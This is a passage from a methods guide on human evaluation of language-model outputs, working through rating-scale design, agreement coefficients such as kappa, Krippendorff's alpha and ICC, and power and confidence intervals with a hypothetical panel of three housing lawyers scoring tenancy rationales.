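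On the vague scale, one lawyer gives the rationale a 4 because the case for the deduction is sound, and another gives it a 2 because the last sentence is an unfounded accusation. On the anchored scale, both should give it a 3, since the accusation does not follow and the answer does not depend on it. If the second lawyer's real objection was to the rude tone, which the anchored scale does not cover, the form may need another criterion.

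Anchors can't remove every disagreement. Lawyers may still disagree about whether every colleague would accept an unstated premise. A rule that everyone can apply may also increase agreement but leave out something an expert would have noticed.

An example for each point on the scale can help. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), researchers chose examples for model judges from sentences that people had already rated. They favoured sentences whose raters agreed and whose average rating was close to the point being illustrated. No sentence averaged 7, so an average of 6.7 or more counted as the top score. The lawyers' practice rationales could supply examples in the same way, although ten rationales may not cover all five points.

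### Midpoints and missing scores

A 3 on the vague scale could mean that the rationale is average, that it mixes good and bad steps, or that the lawyer is unsure. An even number of points removes the middle option, but a lawyer with no clear view then has to guess. Anchoring the 3 with a specific definition removes most of this ambiguity.

When lawyers compare two rationales, the midpoint of the scale means a tie. Belz and Kow started their preference slider in the middle and made raters tick a box to leave it there, so that nobody could record a tie by accident. If the form does not allow ties, three lawyers will always produce a majority, even if all of them are guessing, and their guesses would be unanimous for a quarter of the pairs.

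A "cannot judge" option lets raters distinguish not knowing from having a middling opinion. It is useful when, for example, a rationale relies on Scottish law and one of the lawyers practises only in England. But on a panel of three, each missing score removes a third of the evidence about that rationale. It can also shift the average. If the lawyers would have given 4, 4 and 2, and the one who would have given 2 abstains, the average rises from 3.3 to 4. Researchers should therefore report how often each lawyer abstained and on which model's rationales.

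### One criterion at a time

Scoring all the criteria together saves reading time but risks the halo effect. In *RankME*, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) asked crowdworkers to rate short computer-written texts on a six-point scale. When workers scored naturalness and overall quality in the same task, the two correlated at 0.54. When they scored them in separate tasks, the correlation was −0.01, and the reliability (ICC) of the quality scores rose from 0.02 to 0.41.

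Separation did not help with every criterion. The reliability of informativeness scores fell from 0.93 to 0.78, and their correlation with quality scores rose from 0.00 to 0.54. The researchers had also hidden the source data from workers who rated naturalness on its own. They suspected that informativeness and quality stayed linked because workers could see the data when rating either one.

Three separate passes through 100 rationales could take each lawyer up to 25 hours instead of about eight, though later passes would probably go faster. Giving each lawyer a single criterion would avoid the extra work but leave only one rater per criterion. As a compromise, the lawyers could score comprehension and relevance together and coherence on another day, since coherence requires the closest reading.

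### Rating, choosing between two, or picking the best and worst

Comparisons may detect smaller differences than direct ratings do. Belz and Kow ran three pairs of experiments in which people either rated texts one at a time or moved a slider towards the better of two texts, moving it further the stronger their preference. Over both criteria in all three tasks, they found 115 statistically significant differences between systems with ratings and 157 with preferences, out of a possible 256.

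Preferences had an advantage in two of the tasks, because raters made 2.5 and 3.5 times as many judgements in the preference versions as in the rating versions. In the third task, which concerned references to people in Wikipedia articles, each version used 300 judgements. Preferences revealed more differences in clarity (26 against 19) but slightly fewer in fluency (24 against 27), and agreement between raters showed the same pattern. Comparison may therefore help most with qualities that are hard to score in isolation, and coherence could well be one.

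In the tenancy study, comparing rationales in pairs would require no more reading than rating each one separately, because 50 pairs contain the same 100 rationales. It would also keep differences in strictness from affecting the results, since a harsh lawyer and a lenient one can prefer the same text. However, a preference would not show whether both rationales in a pair were poor.

In best-worst scaling, raters see several texts at once, often four, and pick the best and the worst. With four texts, these two choices settle the order of five of the six pairs, so each screen yields a lot of information. The method suits studies of four or more models. With only two models, researchers would have to group rationales from different questions, and raters might then pick the rationale with the easiest question.

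Popp and colleagues compared these methods. Four models answered a question about a page from a company intranet, and the researchers chose each model's best and worst answer from a set of 20. Twenty people evaluated the eight answers for honesty and comprehensibility, with five people using each of four methods. All twenty also gave spoken and written comments, which were the other two methods. The researchers estimated how many raters each method would need to compare the four models reliably, and what that would cost at €12 an hour.

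| Method | Average time per rater | Raters needed | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating, 5 points | 26 minutes | 32 | €169 |
| Best-worst scaling | 38 minutes | 285 | €2,179 |
| Yes/no | 33 minutes | 382 | €2,492 |
| Pairwise choice | 61 minutes | 299 | €3,673 |

All four methods ranked GPT-4 first overall and Mistral-7B last. Pairwise choice ranked Luminous Base second, while the other three ranked Llama 2 second. Rankings on individual criteria varied more. For example, pairwise choice ranked Llama 2 last for comprehensibility.

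Direct rating was clearly the quickest method, but the estimates of how many raters are needed are rough because they rest on five people per method. Popp and colleagues say the study was too small for meaningful comparisons between the models. The times are also not quite comparable, because people using best-worst scaling judged two criteria and the others judged ten. Direct rating is still the natural choice for three lawyers with limited time, perhaps with a pairwise question for rationales that receive the same score.

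### Whether the scores can be averaged

GPT-4 ranked first under direct rating because the scores were averaged. The best answers from Luminous Base, Llama 2 and Mistral-7B each scored higher overall than either of GPT-4's answers, but those models' worst answers scored much lower. Averaging treats every one-point step as equal, so a gain from 4 to 5 cancels a loss from 2 to 1. But the scale only puts the ratings in order and doesn't show that those two steps are the same size.

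Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) argue in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* that average ratings can misrepresent what raters prefer. They treat a score as an estimate of utility, the benefit a person gets from a text. A model's mean score then estimates its expected utility, but only under conditions that researchers rarely check. They cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers treated the steps on a rating scale as equal and only one justified doing so.

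Even if the steps on the scale were equal, average scores could rank models in the wrong order, because raters have to round. Suppose a lawyer rounds every judgement up to the next whole number. Model A's two rationales deserve 2.9 and 3.9 and get 3 and 4, while model B's both deserve 3.1 and get 4. A is better on average, by 3.4 to 3.1, but B gets the higher average score, 4 to 3.5. Rounding can reverse the order this way only when the true averages are less than a point apart, but those of competing models often are.

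Raters also use different amounts of the scale. Suppose one lawyer uses all of it and scores B one point higher than A, while two cautious lawyers each score A 0.4 higher than B. The panel's mean favours B by 0.07, although two of the three lawyers prefer A. A lawyer who is only stricter doesn't cause this problem if everyone rates both models. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend continuous scales with shared examples of the best and worst possible text. They think this can work for translation but not for open-ended tasks such as storytelling, where good texts are too varied. Rationales probably fall somewhere between the two.

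Their last objection is that averages can show a preference that a company does not have when some outputs are unacceptable. If two chatbots both sometimes produce offensive text, the company may refuse to use either, even if one has higher average quality.

Researchers compared rating stories from 1 to 5 with an alternative, estimating the probability that one writer was better than another. Ninety crowdworkers each read stories for five prompts, written by four sizes of GPT-3 and by people, and judged them both ways. The researchers expected larger models to beat smaller ones, people to beat the smallest model, and people to tie with the largest. The probability estimates matched all five expectations, and the ratings matched two.

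This result is weaker than it looks because the expected order of the models was an assumption, and the ratings did put each larger model ahead of the next smaller one, though two of the gaps were not statistically significant. The new method also needs many raters. Each person gives only one number per pair of models, so a panel of three lawyers would give only three numbers per pair.

#### The case for means

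Other researchers think means are usually adequate. *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales*, a guide for medical educators, supports tests based on means if the sample is large enough and the scores are roughly normally distributed. A simulation study, *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales*, found that such tests lose only a little power on rating scales, and that a sample about 25% larger would offset the loss.

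These findings show that the tests rarely detect a difference in means when there is none. They don't show whether the model with the higher mean is better, which is Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's question.

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) offer more relevant evidence in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, although it comes from wellbeing surveys. They found that the steps between points on people's scales were only mildly unequal. When they re-analysed more than 80 economics papers, they found that plausible inequalities in the steps could reverse the direction of about 20% of the results, and arbitrary inequalities about 60%. The relative sizes of effects were much less secure than their directions. By analogy, a finding that A beats B may well hold if the steps are unequal, but a finding that A's lead on coherence is twice its lead on relevance may not.

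#### A case where the summaries disagree

Suppose that the three lawyers score 50 rationales from each model for coherence, which makes 150 scores per model.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of 5 | 70 | 15 |
| Scores of 4 | 20 | 105 |
| Scores of 3 | 50 | 15 |
| Scores of 2 | 10 | 15 |
| Scores of 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Mean** | **4.0** | **3.8** |
| **Share of 4 or more** | **60%** | **80%** |
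| **Median** | **4** | **4** |

Model A has the higher mean, model B has more scores of at least 4, and the medians are equal. A's mean stays higher only if the step from 3 to 4 is worth less than twice as much as each of the other steps. If a 4 means a rationale is good enough to show to a tenant, that step could easily be worth more than that.

Under Kaiser and Lepinteur's test, no relabelling of the points can reverse a difference between two models if one has the smaller share of scores at or below every point on the scale. Here A has fewer scores of 2 or below but more of 3 or below, so the result depends on how large each step on the scale is taken to be.

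#### Alternatives to the mean

Ordinal models estimate the steps instead of assuming that they are equal. As Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, explain, these models assume that raters have a continuous impression of quality and change their score when it crosses a cut-point. If model B's underlying quality follows a standard normal curve, the cut-points come from its cumulative shares. Ten per cent of its scores are 2 or below, 20% are 3 or below and 90% are 4 or below, which gives cut-points at −1.28, −0.84 and 1.28. A 4 therefore covers almost five times as much of the quality scale as a 3. (In practice, software estimates the cut-points and the difference between the models together.)

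The simplest ordinal model assumes that the curves for models A and B have the same shape and differ only in position. A shift alone can't produce model A's ratings, which include both more 5s and more 3s than model B's, so the researchers would need a version that also lets the spread differ. An ordinal model doesn't assume equal steps between ratings, but it does assume a shape for the underlying curve, which nobody can observe.

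Researchers can reintroduce the assumption of equal steps by accident. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) applies an ordinal model to differences between the ratings of AI and human answers, but subtracting the ratings already treats the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 1 to 2. Some rank-based tests that researchers consider safe also assume equal steps. Syiem and Velloso reviewed 94 papers on human-computer interaction and found that 319 of 527 tests made this assumption, including 154 non-parametric tests.

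The simplest and most useful addition for a panel of three is a table of how often each lawyer gave each score to each model. It keeps the disagreements that averaging hides, and *LLM-Rubric* (2025) also suggests that pooled and separate views of the scores are both useful. The researchers can still report means, but they should decide before rating begins whether a high average or a low number of poor rationales matters more.

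### When nearly every rationale gets a 4 or 5

A scale can't separate texts that all get full marks, as one chatbot's English answers did on four criteria in the asthma study. Milder ceiling effects are common. In *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026), for example, up to 37% of the ratings of understanding were at the top of a seven-point scale.

Suppose model A's rationales are better than model B's by half a standard deviation. If half of B's rationales earn a 5, about 69% of A's will, a difference of roughly ten rationales out of 50. If 95% of B's earn a 5, about 98% of A's will, a difference of only one or two, so one careless score could hide the same improvement. This ceiling effect can also lower chance-corrected agreement coefficients such as kappa, even when raters nearly always give the same score.

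If eight of the ten practice rationales get a 5 from every lawyer, the researchers can change the study before paying for another 100.

They could choose harder questions, such as disputes in which the inventory is missing or two clauses of the agreement conflict. Weak reasoning is more likely to show in these questions, but the results will no longer reflect how the models handle ordinary ones. They can avoid this problem by using both kinds and reporting the results for each separately.

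Researchers can keep the original questions if they make the anchors at the top of the scale finer. On the coherence scale above, they could reserve 5 for rationales that also answer the strongest objection to their conclusion, and move the existing anchors down. This changes the criterion slightly, since a valid argument need not answer objections. Adding a 6 and a 7 without describing them would be worse, because each lawyer would use a different standard for excellence.

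Forced comparison works without new anchors. If both rationales for a question get a 5, the lawyers say which is better. They have to pick one even if the difference is trivial, so they should also say how much the difference matters.

Ratings sometimes cluster at the top of the scale because the rationales have no room to improve. A rationale without contradictions, for example, can't become more consistent. If both models nearly always produce such rationales, consistency is the wrong criterion for choosing between the models.

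## How agreement between raters is calculated

Suppose that the three housing lawyers score five practice rationales for logical coherence on the anchored five-point scale.

| Rationale | Lawyer 1 | Lawyer 2 | Lawyer 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.67 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.33 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.33 |
| **Mean** | **3.8** | **3.2** | **4.0** | **3.67** |

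Three raters each score five rationales. They give identical scores to only one rationale, but all three give the first their highest score and the fifth their lowest. Researchers could truthfully report a coefficient of 0.12 or 0.90 for these 15 scores, depending on which coefficient they chose.

### Percent agreement and kappa

When there are more than two raters, percent agreement can mean either how often all of them agree or how often pairs of them agree. The lawyers are unanimous on one of the five rationales, or 20%. Each rationale has three pairs of lawyers, and 6 of the 15 pairs match, or 40%. Neither figure corrects for agreement by chance. Two people answering yes/no questions by tossing coins would agree half the time. Celikyilmaz and colleagues point out that chance agreement matters most when the scale has few points or raters use some scores much more than others.

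Cohen's kappa corrects for this with two raters:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each score. Lawyers 1 and 2 agree on two rationales out of five, so observed agreement is 0.4. Lawyer 1 scores 20% of the rationales 4 and lawyer 2 scores 60% of them 4, so by chance both would score 4 on 12% of them (20% × 60%). Both would score 2 on 8% (20% × 40%), and they have no other score in common. Chance agreement is therefore 0.2, and kappa is (0.4 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.25. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

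This treats a 4 and a 5 as no closer than a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps as worse:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement)

Disagreement is the average gap in points with linear weights and the average squared gap with quadratic weights. Lawyers 1 and 2 differ by one point on three rationales, so their observed disagreement is 0.6 with either weighting. Pairing each of lawyer 1's scores with each of lawyer 2's gives an average gap of 1.32 and an average squared gap of 2.68. Weighted kappa is therefore 0.55 with linear weights and 0.78 with quadratic weights, so readers can't interpret a reported value unless the paper names the weights.

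Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to larger panels. Observed agreement is the share of matching pairs, here 0.4. Chance agreement is calculated from everyone's scores pooled together, by squaring the share of each score and adding the squares. Of the 15 scores, three are 5s, seven are 4s, two are 3s and three are 2s, which gives 0.316. Fleiss's kappa is therefore (0.4 − 0.316) / (1 − 0.316) = 0.12. The value is so low because most of the lawyers' disagreements are near misses, which are counted as full disagreements. Fleiss's kappa suits unordered categories, such as types of legal error, and needs the same number of ratings for every item.

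Krippendorff's alpha handles ordered scales, any number of raters and missing scores:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Krippendorff's alpha depends on how researchers choose to measure the distance between two scores. The average squared difference is 0.8 between two lawyers' scores for the same rationale and 2.19 between any two of the 15 scores, so alpha is 1 − 0.8/2.19 = 0.63. An ordinal version, which bases distance on how many scores lie between two points on the scale instead of assuming equal steps, gives 0.65. A nominal version, which counts only exact matches as agreement, gives 0.18. If the lawyer who practises only in England skips a rationale about Scottish law, the calculation still uses the other two lawyers' scores for it.

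In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing among these coefficients, James (2026) describes nominal alpha for two raters as equivalent to Cohen's kappa. The two are usually close but not identical, because alpha estimates chance agreement from the raters' pooled scores, while Cohen's kappa uses each rater's scores separately.

### High agreement with a kappa near zero

Two lawyers now give yes/no answers on whether each of 100 rationales is coherent. They disagree on six in both of the cases below.

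| | Mostly coherent | Evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "coherent" | 94 | 47 |
| Both say "incoherent" | 0 | 47 |
| Only lawyer 1 says "incoherent" | 3 | 3 |
| Only lawyer 2 says "incoherent" | 3 | 3 |
| **Percent agreement** | **94%** | **94%** |
| **Chance agreement** | **94.2%** | **50%** |
| **Cohen's kappa** | **−0.03** | **0.88** |

In the first case, the lawyers agree 94% of the time and each says "coherent" 97% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.97² + 0.03² = 0.9418. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418), or about −0.03. In the second, chance agreement is 0.5, so the same 94% agreement gives a kappa of (0.94 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.88.

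Statisticians call the first result the kappa paradox. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, illustrate it with a panel of three who judged the quality of 57 clinical trials, and recommend a coefficient by the statistician Kilem Gwet, AC1, as an alternative. AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, which used it for three readers of medical scans, gives the general form:

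chance agreement = sum of [share of category × (1 − share of category)] / (number of categories − 1)

For the mostly coherent rationales, the chance agreement used in AC1 is 2 × 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.058, so AC1 is (0.94 − 0.058) / (1 − 0.058) = 0.94. For the evenly split rationales, AC1 is 0.88, the same as kappa.

*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains Gwet's objection that kappa estimates chance agreement from all the ratings, although raters do not make most of their ratings by chance. Two careful lawyers may each rate 97% of the rationales "coherent" because 97% of the rationales are coherent. This is a fair criticism of kappa as a measure of agreement, but kappa reflects something that AC1 hides, which is that the lawyers never agreed on which rationales were incoherent. If the study is meant to find bad rationales, these ratings are useless, and an AC1 of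 0.94 would wrongly suggest that they are reliable enough to use.

Kappa is also very unstable here. It would have risen from −0.03 to 0.22 if the lawyers had agreed that just one of the 94 rationales was incoherent. Researchers can avoid this problem by printing the four counts, which takes one line. They can also report agreement for each answer separately. When one lawyer rated a rationale "coherent", the other agreed 97% of the time, but they never agreed that a rationale was "incoherent".

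### An intraclass correlation by hand

For scores on a numerical scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), calculated by splitting the variation in scores by source. The 15 coherence scores vary because some rationales are better than others, some lawyers are stricter than others, and lawyers disagree about particular rationales.

The calculation starts from three mean squares.

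- **Between rationales.** Subtract the overall mean, 3.67, from each rationale's mean, square the results, add them and multiply by the three lawyers. This gives 11.33. Dividing by 4 (one less than the number of rationales) gives 2.83.
- **Between lawyers.** Do the same with the lawyers' means and multiply by the five rationales. This gives 1.73. Dividing by 2 gives 0.87.
- **Remainder.** The squared deviations of all 15 scores from the overall mean add up to 15.33. Subtracting 11.33 and 1.73 leaves 2.27, and dividing by 8 (which is 4 × 2) gives 0.283.

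Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, show how to turn these into variances. The variance due to rationales is (2.83 − 0.283) / 3 = 0.85. The variance due to strictness is (0.87 − 0.283) / 5 = 0.117. The remainder is 0.283. The ICC for absolute agreement is the rationales' share of the total:

0.85 / (0.85 + 0.117 + 0.283) = 0.85 / 1.25 = 0.68

If only the differences between rationales' scores matter, not their absolute level, researchers can leave raters' strictness out of the calculation, which gives the consistency ICC, 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.283) = 0.75. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both this and the absolute-agreement ICC when they differ, because the gap shows how much of the disagreement comes from some raters being stricter than others. Here lawyer 2 looks strict, with a mean of 3.2 against 3.8 and 4.0, but five rationales are too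 few to be sure. The usual test divides the mean square between lawyers by the residual mean square, which gives 3.06, and equally strict lawyers would produce a ratio at least that large about 10% of the time.

#### One lawyer or the mean of three

The value of 0.68 describes the scores of a single lawyer. The researchers will use the mean of three lawyers, which is more reliable because individual quirks partly cancel out. If R is the variance due to rationales and E is all the rest, the ICC for one rater is R / (R + E). Averaging over k raters leaves R unchanged but divides E by k, so the ICC of the mean is R / (R + E/k). Writing this in terms of the single-rater ICC gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

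ICC of the mean = k × single ICC / [1 + (k − 1) × single ICC]

For three lawyers, this is 3 × 0.68 / (1 + 2 × 0.68) = 2.04 / 2.36 = 0.86. The same formula raises the consistency version from 0.75 to 0.90.

The 0.68 measures how reliably one lawyer's scores distinguish between rationales, so it is the relevant figure if the researchers plan to hire one lawyer to score the next thousand. The 0.86 applies to scores averaged over three lawyers and supports using those averages to compare rationales in this study. It does not mean that the lawyers agree closely with each other.

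With a large enough panel, the average rating is reliable even when individual raters hardly agree. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, one group of 265 people rated the accuracy of six items. The ICC was 0.31 for a single rater and 0.99 for the average. If a paper reports only "ICC = 0.99", readers can't tell whether the raters were experts who nearly all agreed or a large group who often disagreed.

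### Choosing a coefficient

The table below compares the coefficients on the lawyers' 15 scores.

| Coefficient | Value here | Raters | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement (pairs) | 40% | Two or more | Any short scale, alongside another coefficient | Ignores chance |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.25 (lawyers 1 and 2) | Two | Yes/no answers, unordered categories | Can be near zero when one answer dominates |
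| Weighted kappa | 0.55 or 0.78 (lawyers 1 and 2) | Two | Ordered scales | Depends on the weights |
| Fleiss's kappa | 0.12 | Three or more | Unordered categories | No credit for near misses |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.65 (ordinal) | Two or more | Most scales, including studies with missing scores | Depends on the measure of distance |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.28 | Two or more | Yes/no answers when one is rare | Can be high when raters never agree on the rare answer |
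| ICC, one rater | 0.68 or 0.75 | Two or more | Scores treated as numbers | Assumes equal steps, has many versions |
| ICC, mean of three | 0.86 or 0.90 | Two or more | Averages of such scores | Easy to mistake for close agreement |

Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark warn in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* that, with so many coefficients available, researchers who want to defend a rating method could search for the one that makes it look most reliable. Researchers can avoid this by choosing a coefficient before rating begins, based on how the study will use the scores. If a rationale must score at least 4 before the model's makers will show it to tenants, differences in the lawyers' strictness can affect which rationales pass, so the researchers need a coefficient that measures absolute agreement. If they only want to know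 which of two models scores higher, and every lawyer rates both, those differences cancel out and a coefficient that measures consistency is enough.

Differences in strictness no longer cancel out if the lawyers divide the work. If a different three lawyers score each rationale, one rationale may do badly because it happened to get three strict lawyers. With no overlap between the groups, the reliability of the averages falls from 0.90 to 0.86, even when they are used only to compare rationales. Ten Hove and colleagues give formulas for groups that partly overlap.

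If three lawyers all score every rationale on a five-point scale, the absolute-agreement ICC is a good main statistic to report, both for a single rater and for the mean of the three. Ordinal alpha is a better choice if scores are missing or if the researchers doubt that the steps on the scale are equal.

### Where "substantial" and "excellent" come from

Papers often describe a coefficient with a word. The most common labels for kappa come from Landis and Koch (1977), who call 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Krippendorff proposed a stricter standard for alpha, saying researchers should discard data below 0.67 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.8. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2018) point out in *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks* that these cut-offs are arbitrary, and that Krippendorff later treated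 even 0.8 as a low standard.

*A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) classifies ICC values below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 as good and above 0.9 as excellent. It offers these ranges as a rule of thumb and states that there are no standard values for acceptable reliability.

Other papers use different bands. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* wrongly attributes to Koo and Li a scale on which 0.60 to 0.74 is good and 0.75 or more is excellent. *A systematic review of recommendations on screening strategies for breast cancer* calls 0.61 to 0.80 "considerable" and anything higher "very good". Depending on the bands used, the lawyers' single-rater ICC of 0.68 is moderate, good or considerable, and the ICC of 0.86 for their averaged ratings is good, excellent or very good.

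Applying one coefficient's labels to another adds to the confusion. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians' diagnoses had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, so the same ratings showed "moderate" agreement by kappa and "substantial" agreement by AC1. For this reason, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against applying Landis and Koch's labels to AC1. Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017), in *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, cite Landis and Koch to describe an ICC of 0.45 as moderate, though Koo and Li would call it poor. The paper does not name the version of the ICC, so readers can't tell whether 0.45 is the reliability of a single rater's scores or of an average across raters.

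Labels for ICC values don't account for how much the sampled rationales differ in quality. Five rationales of nearly equal quality would have lowered the ICC, however carefully the lawyers rated them.

### How precise a coefficient is

A coefficient calculated from only five rationales is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the lawyers' single-rater ICC of 0.68 runs from about 0.19 to 0.95. Koo and Li recommend labelling the interval rather than the estimate, which here would give "poor to excellent". They suggest using at least 30 varied items and three raters, but the interval can still be wide at that size. With three raters and a consistency ICC of 0.5, it runs from about 0.28 to 0.70 with 30 items and from 0.38 to 0.61 with 100.

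In the AgreeStat chapter *Intraclass Correlation & Multivariate Analysis*, Gwet suggests calculating how likely each reliability label is to be correct. In the chapter's example, four measurements of lung function for each of 15 children had an ICC of 0.752, with an interval from 0.557 to 0.894. The estimate is barely "good" on Koo and Li's scale, but the probability that the true value is at least 0.75 was only about 54%, so Gwet settles on "moderate".

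Researchers can use the bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval for kappa or alpha. They draw 100 rationales at random from their set of 100, allowing repeats, recalculate the coefficient, and do this a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For the evenly split yes/no answers above, a standard approximation gives an interval for kappa of about 0.79 to 0.97. This method resamples the rationales but not the two lawyers, so the interval does not show how closely two other lawyers would agree.

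A p-value usually tests whether raters agree more than they would by chance, which is a very low bar for experts who have read the same definition. It therefore can't replace a measure of how much they agree.

### What three experts can show about two models

Agreement between raters affects what the researchers can conclude about the models. Suppose the three lawyers score both models' rationales for 50 questions. On average, the first lawyer rates model A 0.2 points higher than model B, the second 0.5 and the third 0.8.

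The simplest analysis treats all 150 differences (50 questions × 3 lawyers) as independent. If their standard deviation is about 1, the standard error is 1/√150, or 0.08, and the 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from 0.34 to 0.66. This interval may make A's lead look more certain than it is, because the differences come from only three lawyers and each lawyer's taste affects 50 of them.

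To estimate what lawyers in general would think, the researchers should treat the three lawyers' averages as three observations. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.3, so the standard error is 0.3/√3 = 0.173. The multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96, because three observations estimate very poorly how much lawyers vary. The interval is 0.5 ± 0.745, or −0.25 to 1.25. Although all three lawyers prefer model A, the data are compatible with lawyers in general slightly preferring B.

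Having the same lawyers score more rationales would narrow only the first interval. If they scored 500 questions and their averages stayed at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the first interval would shrink to between 0.45 and 0.55, and the second would not change. Adding lawyers would make the second interval much narrower. With the same mean and spread, it would run from 0.02 to 0.98 with four lawyers and from 0.19 to 0.81 with six. With only two lawyers, the multiplier would be 12.7, and the interval would be more than five points wide on a five-point scale.

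#### Are these the only raters who matter?

Researchers can avoid the wide interval by limiting their claim to these three lawyers. Statisticians then call the raters fixed, whereas random raters represent a wider group. Koo and Li accept fixed raters when "the selected raters are the only raters of interest". But ten Hove and colleagues argue that this is almost never so, because raters are nearly always a sample of the people who could have done the job, and a repeat of the study would probably use others. They think even the judges of the US Supreme Court should count as random, since the court's membership changes and other candidates exist.

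This argument is convincing for most studies of rationales, because a reader choosing between two models has no special interest in the opinions of three particular lawyers. But ten Hove and colleagues acknowledge that treating raters as random does not make them a random sample. If the three lawyers share one firm's habits, even the interval from −0.25 to 1.25 is too narrow.

#### Mixed models and generalizability theory

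The interval from −0.25 to 1.25 allows for other lawyers but not for other questions. A mixed model can allow for both. It describes each of the 150 differences as the sum of four parts:

difference = A's average lead + this lawyer's leaning + this question's leaning + remainder

The average lead is a fixed effect, a single number that the researchers want to know. The leanings are random effects, which the model treats as draws from wider populations of lawyers and questions. Suppose that the variances are 0.08 for lawyers, 0.40 for questions and 0.50 for the remainder. The standard error of A's lead is then

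√(0.08 / lawyers + 0.40 / questions + 0.50 / (lawyers × questions))

| Design | Differences to collect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 lawyers, 50 questions | 150 | 0.19 |
| 3 lawyers, 500 questions | 1,500 | 0.17 |
| 6 lawyers, 50 questions | 300 | 0.15 |

Doubling the number of lawyers reduces the standard error more than asking ten times as many questions, at a fifth of the cost. With three lawyers, the standard error cannot fall below √(0.08/3), or about 0.16, however many questions they are asked.

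Generalizability theory applies the same reasoning to measurement in general. A generalizability study estimates how much variance comes from items, raters and their combinations, as the ICC example did. A decision study then uses those estimates to predict how reliable other designs would be. For the five practice rationales, the predicted reliability would be 0.81 for the mean of two lawyers' ratings, 0.86 for three lawyers and 0.91 for five. The researchers could use these predictions to decide whether a fourth or fifth lawyer is worth the fee, although predictions from so few rationales are very rough.

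Mixed models don't solve the problem of having very few raters. The three lawyers' standard deviation of 0.3 has a 95% interval from about 0.16 to 1.9, and software may estimate the variance between lawyers as zero because the three happened to agree. The model then treats the ratings as almost independent, which makes its interval misleadingly narrow. For panels of two to four, the simple calculation with the raters' averages is a useful check.

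#### Power

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, note that the median human evaluation of generated text uses 100 items, and conclude that most typical designs have too little power to detect small differences between models.

The tenancy study could miss a real difference between the models even if its lawyers perfectly represented the profession. Suppose that model A's true lead is 0.3 points and that the score differences on each question, averaged over the lawyers, have a standard deviation of 1. With 50 questions, the lead would be statistically significant only a little more than half the time.

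A difference between models is even harder to detect if the result must also hold for lawyers outside the panel. If A's true lead is 0.5 and lawyers' averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, a panel of three has about a 37% chance of detecting the lead, while a panel of six has about a 90% chance. A finding of no significant difference from three experts is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good.

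### Testing several criteria at once

Testing more criteria raises the probability of a false positive. If the two models are equally good and the researchers test three independent criteria at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. With eight criteria it is 34%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so with three criteria each test needs a p-value below about 0.017. Holm's method, which is never less powerful, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Both methods are conservative when criteria overlap, as relevance and coherence often do.

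With very small panels, correcting for multiple comparisons widens confidence intervals a lot. For the lawyers who gave model A leads of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the Bonferroni interval for one of three criteria is about −0.8 to 1.8. It is better to name one main criterion in advance, test that, and present the others as exploratory.

Researchers also need to calculate agreement separately for each criterion. Suppose that lawyers give every rationale a 4 or 5 for comprehension and a 1 or 2 for coherence, choosing between the two scores at random each time. Alpha is zero for each criterion, but if the researchers pool all the scores, it rises to about 0.9 because every lawyer scores comprehension higher than coherence. The single agreement figure in the patent study by Yoo and colleagues could reflect a milder version of this effect.

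Gwet's chapter raises the opposite concern, that separate coefficients ignore the links between criteria and may misrepresent overall agreement. It describes methods that combine several measurements of the same item into one coefficient. These methods are more useful for medical images with many related measurements than for three ratings that researchers mean to interpret separately.

### When experts legitimately disagree

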